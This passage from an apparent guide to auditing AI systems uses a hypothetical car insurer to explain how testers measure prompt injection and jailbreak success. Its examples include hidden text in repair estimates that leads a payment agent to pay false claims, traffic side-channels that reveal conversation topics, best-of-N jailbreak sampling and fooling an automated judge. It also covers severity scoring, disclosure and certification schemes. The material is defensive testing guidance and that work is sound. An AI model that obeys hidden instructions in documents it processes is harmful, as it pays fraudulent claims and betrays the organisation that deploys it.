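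The observer could be an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, and needs no account with the service. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2024 that a language model could use these lengths to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's answers accurately and infer the topic of 55%. Several providers responded by adding random padding or sending tokens in groups.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack meant only to detect whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. They tested it on 28 language models and, for most of them, could identify the topic from packet sizes and timing, even when the service sent tokens in groups. These were laboratory tests, and an observer on a busy network would also have to separate the conversation from other traffic.

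A policyholder might ask the assistant whether her cover remains valid after a drink-driving conviction. To test whether an observer could recognise this question, the testers record the encrypted traffic from several hundred conversations on that topic and several thousand on others. They train a classifier on only the sizes and times of the traffic, then test it on new recordings. Very few real conversations will concern the topic, so the testers should report how many of them the classifier finds at a very low false-positive rate, as with membership inference.

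The testers repeat the test with padding and with larger groups of tokens. Padding uses more bandwidth, and larger groups make the answer appear in bursts. The insurer could also wait for the complete answer and pad it to one of a few fixed sizes, which removes most of the signal but makes the policyholder wait. The testers need to record both connections, from the policyholder to the insurer and from the insurer to the model's provider, because protecting one doesn't protect the other.

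## Judging findings: success rates, severity, repair and retesting

Suppose the insurer's testers submit 200 false claims with hidden text in the repair estimates, and the payment agent pays 12 of them. In ordinary software, one working attack is usually enough to confirm a flaw, because repeating the request gives the same result. Here the agent refused 188 claims much like the 12 it paid. If the testers had stopped after one claim, they would probably have reported that the agent was safe, or, if that claim had been paid, that the agent always pays such claims.

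NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* attributes the difficulty of judging findings to the ordinary testing practice of comparing each output with one expected value. OWASP therefore wants testers to report how often they can reproduce a finding, instead of a single pass or fail.

### What counts as a try

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the report defines four things:

- The trial is one complete run of the attack. At the insurer, a trial starts with an uploaded estimate and ends with the agent's decision, and the testers reset the agent's notes before each one.
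- The goal is the result that counts as success, such as an approved payment on the test ledger for an accident that the contract excludes.
- The sampling settings control how the model picks each token. The most important is usually temperature. At zero the model nearly always takes the likeliest token, and at higher values it takes unlikely ones more often. The testers should use the production settings and record them with the model version.
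- The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal, along with what the attacker learns between tries.

### From 12 successes to a range

Twelve successes in 200 trials is 6%, but another 200 trials might well produce 8 successes or 17. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials, its ends are

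( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. For a single failed trial it runs from 0 to 79%, which is why one failure says so little.

Attackers can usually try again. If each try has a 6% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so an attacker succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. Across the interval for the per-try success rate, that chance ranges from 83% to 99.5%.

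A system may also have a real weakness even if every attack in a test fails. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 trials would all fail about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. For other large numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate success rate at which all of them would fail 5% of the time.

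The insurer's rule for altered photographs allows one success in a hundred, so 300 trials without a success would be barely enough to support it. The rules for the payment agent allow no violations, and no number of trials can establish that there will be none. To meet those rules, the insurer needs a control in ordinary software that blocks forbidden payments whatever the model outputs.

### When tries are not independent

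Those calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Suppose the 200 trials used 20 different hidden texts ten times each, and all 12 successes came from two of the texts. Those two would work about 60% of the time, and the other 18 may never work.

The average is still 6%, but no single text succeeds at that rate. An attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it 50 times succeeds about 10% of the time, not 95%. An attacker who has found one of the two good texts succeeds within five tries about 99% of the time. The interval also changes, because the sample size is now the 20 texts. If two of 20 texts work, the share of all such texts that work could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

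Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks show the same effect. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

A filter that blocks an account after several suspicious uploads can make the result of one trial depend on earlier ones. A hosted model may also change partway through the test. Testers should therefore record each trial's result, text, time and model version so that they can check for these effects afterwards.

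A more serious problem is that random trials simulate an attacker who never learns. A real fraudster who sees the agent ask for a handler's name will add a name to the next estimate. Several published defences stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. The insurer's report should give the success rate for the fixed set, which is useful for comparing versions. It should separately state what a skilled tester achieved in a given number of hours by adapting to the agent's responses.

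### Comparing rates from different studies

Buyers often compare published attack success rates to choose a model or a filter. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound because the rates measure different things. They add that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually means the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked.

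A study by Huang and colleagues of jailbreaks on a Llama 2 chat model reported success rates of 89% for its own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while GCG used only one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

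When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for single answers stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with the temperature. This can happen when successes are spread across more requests. If two requests in ten always succeed and eight never do, both rates are 20%. If all ten succeed 20% of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

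Plain repetition can therefore succeed about as often as elaborate attacks. On another Llama 2 model, the researchers sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature and achieved 83% of the attack goals. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had achieved 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but anyone who sells a new attack tool or a defence against one should have to compare it with repetition.

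The choice of goals can distort a rate as well. That earlier study counted answers to 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that the list is bad. The insurer can make the same mistake if its "false" claims include some that the contract covers, so a claims handler should check the list before the test begins.

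### Judges that miscount

The test ledger shows whether the agent approved a payment. It is harder to tell whether the policy assistant misled someone about flood cover, and testers with thousands of answers usually use an automated judge to sort them. The judge may be a specially trained classifier or an ordinary chat model given grading instructions.

Judges make two kinds of error, and the reported rate depends on both:

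reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose 2% of attacks on the assistant work, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The reported success rate is then 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false. Testers who know the TPR and FPR can recover the true rate: (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 2%.

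Repeated attempts increase the chance of at least one false positive. With a false positive rate of 5%, the judge will flag at least one of 50 answers about 92% of the time, even if no attack works.

The same judge can also make one system look safer than another that fails equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail in half of the attacks, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so on average it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

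The size of these errors depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a dedicated classifier with three chat models. The classifier recognised 97.4% of real successes, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were real successes. The chat models' flags were about as reliable, with 81% to 94% correct, but the models recognised between 6% and 65% of real successes.

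*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results from comparing four judges with about 6,600 human labels on the answers of four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and keeps the best looked strongest, but it ranked weakest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

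Those figures probably exaggerate how bad judges are in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. It also left out any successful attacks that the first judge missed, so we can't tell from the labels how many there were. For an audit, the most important finding is the narrower one that flagged answers need checking, especially those that came from a long series of tries.

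An attacker may deliberately fool the judge. Gao used access to the dedicated classifier's weights to alter answers so that the classifier no longer recognised 21 of 30 real successes.

The insurer's testers can avoid most of this by choosing goals that software can check exactly, such as a ledger entry or a planted detail in an answer. To check for misleading advice, they can read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

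### What CVSS assumes

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does, so testers also rate severity. Most scores out of ten in vulnerability records come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose specification is published by FIRST, an incident-response association. In version 4.0, the assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. The assessor then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems the attack affects. A calculator turns these answers into a score.

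CVSS works well for a flaw such as the unsafe loading of a pickle file, because the flaw is in a known version of a known product, an exploit works whenever its conditions are met, and the damage follows from what the software can do.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is less suited to attacks that manipulate a model than to ordinary software flaws. An assessor can rate an attack's complexity as low or high but can't record that it works 6% of the time. The damage also depends mostly on the tools connected to the model, so a score for one product is a poor guide to the severity of the same attack on another. Assessors can disagree widely even about a single product, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did when they scored EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

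### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has tried to adapt CVSS in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current draft to 19 March. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more severe. For example, a database injection exposes data in a reporting tool, but in an agent it could also lead the agent to email the data to a competitor.

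The assessor first works out the CVSS score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics. The calculation is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten values / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

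The attacker plants the estimate over the internet, using an ordinary policyholder's account and without help from the insurer's staff. If the assessor rates the damage to integrity as low because no payment can exceed €500, the CVSS score is 5.3, or Medium. The payment agent's ten values might be as follows.

| Characteristic | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Pays small claims without a handler |
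| Tools | 0.5 | Can write to the payment service, within narrow limits |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in the claim file directly influences payments |
| Context | 0.5 | Uses the claim file and contract, but no wider signals |
| Varying behaviour | 1 | Nothing outside the model checks the decision about cover |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not its reasons |
| Persistence | 1 | Keeps notes from one claim to the next |
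| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses the same account |
| Other agents | 0.5 | Consults the policy assistant |
| Self-modification | 0 | Cannot change its prompt or tools |

The values add up to 6, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 2.7. The final score is 8.0, which OWASP classes as High. An assessor who disagreed about one or two values would still get High, since the sum would have to fall to 3.5 for the finding to drop to Medium.

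Because of that stability, the scheme may not help much in deciding what to repair first. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up High or Critical, including one that starts with a CVSS score of 2.1. OWASP warns against averaging the scores or ranking findings within a band, because the distances between scores don't correspond to amounts of harm. It also calls the 0.67 provisional. How often an attack works still has almost no influence on the result.

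### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates severity by category instead of by formula. It introduced the categories in August 2023 as an extension of the scale it already used for reported flaws (Microsoft, 2023). It rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to Important.

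For attacks that reveal information, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a confidential model is Critical, reconstructing confidential training records is Important, and working out whether a confidential record was in the training data is Moderate. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability. It handles offensive or dangerous content separately and gives it no severity rating.

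Under this scheme, an assessor could rate the planted estimate Critical or much lower. The agent performs a privileged action without anyone at the insurer having to click. But the policyholder is the agent's user in this claim and is part of the fraud, so the action isn't obviously on behalf of "another user". An assessor who counts the insurer as the victim would choose Critical, while one who reads "another user" strictly would treat the finding as manipulated output. Microsoft wrote the categories for products in which users have mailboxes and files to steal, so they fit an insurer's payments awkwardly.

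So the same finding is Medium under CVSS alone, High under AIVSS and possibly Critical under Microsoft's scheme. The report should name the scheme and show the answers that produced the score.

### Autonomy, persistence, spread and irreversibility

In its testing guide, OWASP suggests ranking flaws in agents by how much the agent can do alone, whether the effect lasts across sessions, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The ten characteristics in AIVSS cover the first three but not irreversibility.

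At the insurer, a wrong payment is hard to recover once a dishonest garage has spent it, while a handler can easily correct a wrong label on a photograph. A false note in the agent's memory may matter more than the payment that came with it, because the note can affect every later claim from the same garage.

The insurer can also estimate its loss directly. A hundred false claims of €490 each, with a 6% success rate, would cost it about €2,900. If a gang found one of the two texts that work 60% of the time, the same hundred claims would cost about €29,000. These estimates are rough, but a finance director can understand them more easily than a score of 8.0.

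### Choosing a repair

Developers usually repair a conventional flaw with a patch that removes the faulty code. A manipulated model rarely has faulty code to remove, so its owner has to choose among different kinds of measures.

| Repair | Effect on the planted estimate | How it can fail or cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The parser stops extracting invisible text | The attacker puts the same words in visible text or in the claim description |
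| Retraining | The model obeys such text less often | New wordings may still work, and other behaviour may change; the insurer can't retrain its hosted model |
| Filtering | A second model rejects suspicious estimates | Attackers reword the text, and honest estimates with instructions in them get stuck |
| Reduced permissions | The payment service refuses claims without an independent record of cover | Rules in ordinary software may be too crude for complicated contracts |
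| Human confirmation | A handler approves every payment | Handlers get tired, or rely on a summary that the attacker has influenced |

Testers can check patches and reduced permissions directly, while retraining and filtering only change the odds that an attack succeeds. Still, a filter that cuts the attack success rate from 6% to 1% is worth having if the payment service also limits the damage.

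OWASP advises that if most of a finding's score comes from the uplift, the owner should reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since fixing the underlying flaw would change little. For the planted estimate, requiring a handler for every payment and removing the agent's notes would lower the sum of the ten values from 6 to 4. That would reduce the score only to 7.1, which is still High. If the testers then showed that these safeguards hold under attack, the mitigation factor of 0.67 would reduce the score to 4.8, a larger drop than the one from adding the safeguards.

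Any of these repairs can move the weakness elsewhere. NVISO asserts that proposed mitigations for prompt injection often introduce new ways to attack, though it gives no data. For example, a filter that uses a language model has to process the hostile text and may follow instructions in it, and a new approval screen lets the attacker try to deceive the person who approves requests.

Repairs can also cost more than the fraud they prevent. If the agent pays 1,000 small claims a week and a handler needs five minutes to confirm each one, the checks take about 83 hours. The insurer might reasonably ask for confirmation only when the contract has exclusions that depend on the circumstances of the accident.

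### What a retest has to repeat

The simplest retest runs the original attack again, but a few failed attacks are weak evidence that the repair worked. Even without a repair, an attack with a 6% success rate fails 50 times in a row about 5% of the time. A drop in the number of successful attacks can also be due to chance. If the agent paid 12 of 200 claims before the repair and 4 of 200 afterwards, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

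Testers should run the old and new versions side by side, in random order. Otherwise they may mistake a change that the hosted model's provider made in the meantime for an effect of the repair. NVISO notes that a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero make runs easier to reproduce, which helps testers find the cause of a failure. The reported rate should still be measured with the production settings.

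A full retest covers more than the original attack:

- the same hidden texts, with enough trials to detect the improvement the insurer needs
- variations of those texts, and the same texts by other routes, such as a claim description or a stored note
- a new search by a tester who knows how the repair works
- direct requests to any control that the repair added, without the model
- a few hundred ordinary claims, to count how many the system now delays or wrongly refuses
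- attacks from earlier findings, in case the repair has reopened one of them

If retesting shows only that the original attack no longer works, the report should describe that attack as blocked, not the weakness as fixed. The team can rerun the saved tests whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, and at scheduled re-audits.

### A complete finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a report to connect what the attacker could do with the objective that failed. They would record the vulnerable interface, the attacker's capability, the resulting behaviour, the success rate or the conditions for reproducing that behaviour, the objective, the impact and the recommended repair. The insurer's finding might look like this.

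| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A policyholder working with a dishonest garage; no access to staff accounts |
| Route | Invisible text in a repair estimate, through the parser, into the agent's prompt |
| Conditions | Model version, prompt version, production temperature and dates; notes reset before each trial |
| Goal | An approved payment on the test ledger for an excluded accident |
| Result | 12 of 200 trials (6%; 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2% if trials are independent), all from 2 of 20 texts |
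| Comparison | No payments in 200 trials of the same claims without hidden text |
| Objective broken | No submitted text may cause payment of an uncovered claim |
| Impact | Up to €500 per claim, hard to recover; a false note may affect later claims |
| Severity | AIVSS 8.0 (High), with the ten values attached |
| Cause | The decision about cover depends on two language models and no independent check |
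| Repair | The payment service requires a record of cover that the agent can't write |
| Not tested | Attacks spread over several weeks of correspondence |

The comparison row rules out occasional misreading of parking exclusions as the whole explanation, and the cause row shows why the repair has to cover more than the parser.

The report of a finding also has to be short enough for someone to act on. At a July 2026 forum described by the CVE Program (2026), open-source maintainers complained about long AI-written reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Speakers asked for the minimum detail needed to reproduce a flaw, along with a demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. Most of the discussion was about ordinary bugs found by AI tools. For a flaw in a model's behaviour, the demonstration should include the number of trials, because a maintainer who tries it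 only once may otherwise reject a real finding.

### Disclosure and CVE numbers

When testers find a flaw in a vendor's product, they normally report it privately and give the vendor time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, that this depends on vendors accepting and rewarding such reports. Testers should first check what the vendor's policy covers. Microsoft, for example, would not count an extracted system prompt alone as a vulnerability.

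Valid reports of prompt injection grew by 540% in 2025, according to figures NVISO cites from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

Once a vendor confirms a flaw in ordinary software, the flaw usually gets a CVE number, which customers can use to look up whether they are affected. There is no settled practice for flaws in model behaviour. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should usually go to the framework or application that loads a model. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model alone seldom comes with such guarantees. An application also has an owner who can ship a fix.

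*No CVE No Problem*, from the security company Zafran, describes what this approach leaves out. The cause of a problem may lie in the weights, the retrieval software, the tools or the hosting, and there may be no version that fixes it. Zafran says prompt injection issues typically get no CVE number, and gives seven issues in ChatGPT as an example. If fifty applications contain the same backdoored model, fifty separate records could also hide the common cause.

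The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on the question in October 2025. Its AI working group took a view close to NVIDIA's, that most problems arise in applications. The Board wanted clearer guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a general weakness.

Some prompt injection flaws, such as EchoLeak, do get CVE numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists 32 vulnerability records that cite the standard category for prompt injection. The true number may be higher, because a record can describe such a flaw without citing the category. A customer who finds no CVE records for a product has therefore learned little about how its model behaves.

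The insurer's finding contains two separate flaws. If the parser extracts invisible text, contrary to its documentation, other companies have the same problem, and the testers should report it to the parser's developers, who can request a CVE number. The missing check on cover exists only in the insurer's system, so it belongs in the insurer's register of flaws. The two working texts should be stored where only the testers and the people making the repair can read them.

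## Who audits, how often and under which rules

The insurer's finding about planted estimates lists a model version, a prompt version and the dates of the trials. If the provider replaces the model next month, the 6% success rate will apply to a service that customers no longer use. Most of the audit report has the same limit, so the owner has to decide when to test again. Anyone else who relies on the report also needs to know who tested the system and under which rules.

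### What makes an audit go out of date

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A company can change how the product behaves without changing the model, by enabling a tool, relaxing a filter or editing the system prompt. They call this "configuration drift".

Some changes come from outside the company. The provider of a hosted model can update it while the insurer's own code stays the same. A new attack also weakens old evidence, even if nothing in the system has changed, because an agent that resisted every attack known in March wasn't tested against one published in June.

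| Change | Example at the insurer | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The quarterly retraining of the photo classifier | Results on altered photographs, backdoors and privacy | Those tests, on the new version |
| New prompt | A developer shortens the agent's instructions | Success rates for planted text | Saved attacks and a set of ordinary claims |
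| New tool | The agent can now send email | The conclusion that it had no way to send data out | The data-flow diagram, direct requests to the tool, attacks that aim at it |
| New data source | The assistant starts searching garages' websites | The list of people who can put text in the prompt | Attacks through the new source |
| New attack | Researchers publish a way past the insurer's filter | Earlier failed attacks on the filter | The new attack, adapted to the insurer |

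Audit results for controls in ordinary software stay valid longer. If the payment service enforces a €500 limit on every request, a new language model doesn't change that limit, so testers need to repeat the check only when someone changes the payment service. This also makes limits in ordinary software cheaper to audit over time.

### Annual reviews, triggered reviews and continuous tests

Brundage and colleagues would set how often each subject is checked by how fast it changes. They suggest annual or half-yearly reviews for governance, incident response and the general state of security. At the insurer, these reviews would cover who can change training labels and who approves a new release. An annual review is also a good time to hire skilled testers for several weeks to look for new attacks.

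The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes auditing guidelines for companies that provide AI applications. Under these guidelines, companies should have an independent audit at least once every 12 months, and auditors should look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

An annual review alone would examine only one in four versions of the insurer's classifier. Quarterly tests would also fall short if they always took place in the week before retraining, because each would examine a version that the insurer was about to replace. The insurer should test each new version before customers use it.

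A triggered review suits new releases, new tools and incidents, but someone has to decide which changes are important enough to trigger one. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this, including on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. The insurer could decide that a new model, tool or data source always triggers a review, while an edited prompt does so only if it changes the results of saved tests. Ten small edits could still add up to a large change without triggering a review, which is one reason to keep the annual review.

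Continuous tests suit behaviour that can change on any day. Suppose the insurer runs 50 saved attacks every night on a copy of the payment agent, and 1% of attempts normally succeed. If a single success set off the alarm, it would go off on about 40% of nights with nothing wrong, and staff would soon ignore it. If the alarm needed four successes, chance alone would set it off about once in 20 months. Should the success rate rise to 6%, this alarm would go off on about 35% of nights, so the insurer would have a 95% chance of noticing within a week. (These figures assume that the attempts are independent.)

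The nightly run contains only known attacks, so it doesn't replace the skilled testers at the annual review.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval. AI products change much more often than airlines do, so a certificate would rarely be valid if every edit suspended it. The proposal therefore depends on agreement about which changes count as material, and there is none yet.

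### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* mainly concerns the companies that develop frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It sorts audits of these companies into four levels according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

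| Level | What the auditors get | Duration and rough cost | What they could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Already, in early pilots |
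| 2, moderate | A partial view of the internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
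| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure; surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors might report that in three weeks of queries they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would still be trusting much of what the company says about itself. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether managers followed the release rules. They also use a statistical signature to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

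Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, and their dates for both assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The date by which they expected the methods for level 2 to be ready has passed, but that doesn't show that any company has completed such an audit. The cost figures are loose estimates.

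The levels can help a car insurer interpret its model provider's audit report, although the insurer has no use for level 4, which is meant partly for checking international agreements. A level 1 report on the provider's best-known model is weak evidence about a version customised for insurers, or about how well the provider protects its weights.

Companies already show penetration testers sensitive information under controlled terms, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse an audit. The market for security testers is also established, and a lead auditor can hire them or use their work.

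The lead auditor has to see those testers' findings even if the company hired them separately. Otherwise the penetration testers and the AI specialists may each assume that the other group is checking for poisoned training data. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar gap between a company's product and its internal systems, since a company may protect its public interface well but its stored weights badly. They also want auditors to keep some loosely structured red teaming, because a standard procedure can miss new kinds of failure.

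### AIUC-1, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A company that sells an agent can't let every customer test it, so it may pay for one audit and show the result to all of them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme for this purpose in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

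The AIUC-1 certificate depends on an annual audit, with technical tests every quarter between audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several controls that require third-party tests at least every three months, including tests for harmful answers and for answers outside the agent's purpose.

In an AIUC-1 audit, the auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC updates the list of controls every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to.

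Zeltser, a security executive, objects that the AIUC-1 scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and which tools and data flows to include. A seller could certify an agent that only summarises claims, and the insurer could mistake the certificate for evidence about a version that pays claims. Zeltser also objects that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, without an outside accreditation body.

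The seller also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser points to the same problem with SOC 2, an older kind of audit report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about the reports' credibility.

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

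AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is reasonable if AIUC bears a large share of those losses, but the incentive is much weaker if another insurer pays most of the claims and AIUC mainly earns commission. A buyer should therefore ask who carries the risk.

Despite these objections, Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone has tested an agent's controls. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

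The two established alternatives examine different things.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI agent and the controls around it | A service company's general controls, for example over access to customers' data | How an organisation manages its AI, including policies, responsibilities and risks |
| Who sets the criteria | AIUC | The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC |
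| Who examines | An auditor accredited by AIUC, plus AIUC's technical testers | An accountancy firm | An accredited certification body |
| Result | A certificate, with a yearly audit | A report with the auditor's opinion, not a certificate | A certificate valid for three years |
| Attacks on the agent | At least quarterly | Outside its usual scope | Not its purpose |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then examine how well it works in practice. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* summarises a 2025 companion standard for certification bodies, which covers topics including how to choose an audit team and how much time an audit needs.

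The insurer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still pay the planted estimates. The certificate would indicate that the insurer has a working process for assessing AI risks, but an auditor can confirm that without sending the agent any hostile documents. A SOC 2 report might show that the insurer removes the accounts of employees who leave, which helps protect the claims database but doesn't prevent prompt injection.

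In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is in a pilot phase and should fully launch in early 2027.

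The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 examination covers the company around the agent and AIUC-1 covers the agent. It would resolve Zeltser's main objection only if it also separated AIUC's roles. SOC 2 itself may soon include more of what AIUC-1 covers. The AICPA is accepting comments on new criteria until mid-January 2027, and the accountancy firm KPMG expects the changes to address AI.

### What laws and commitments require in December 2026

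A rule can require a company to test its security, or to let an outsider check whether it complies with its obligations. The results can differ, because a company could pass a compliance audit by carefully following a weak security plan, or break a reporting rule despite excellent penetration tests.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Security testing | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Not by name, but the system must resist attacks | No |
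| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models who sign it | Yes | Some outside security reviews, but no general audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No specific test | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, which must organise work on standards for auditors | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits | No | No, but auditors must register |
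| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission, which must study licences for auditors | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | No specific test | Yes, but voluntary |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must, where appropriate, address threats including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify which tests to use, but a developer would struggle to show that a system resists adversarial examples without testing it against some.

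The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling car claims, so Article 15 probably doesn't bind the hypothetical insurer. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the Act's current text before planning around either pair of dates.

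Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it set a goal of securing their models against at least outside criminals and insiders. The code lists frequent red teaming, bug bounties and, where a company lacks the expertise, outside security reviews as ways to check that protection.

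**US states.** Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the new state laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that favours third-party audits, and its staff advised lawmakers on some of the laws.

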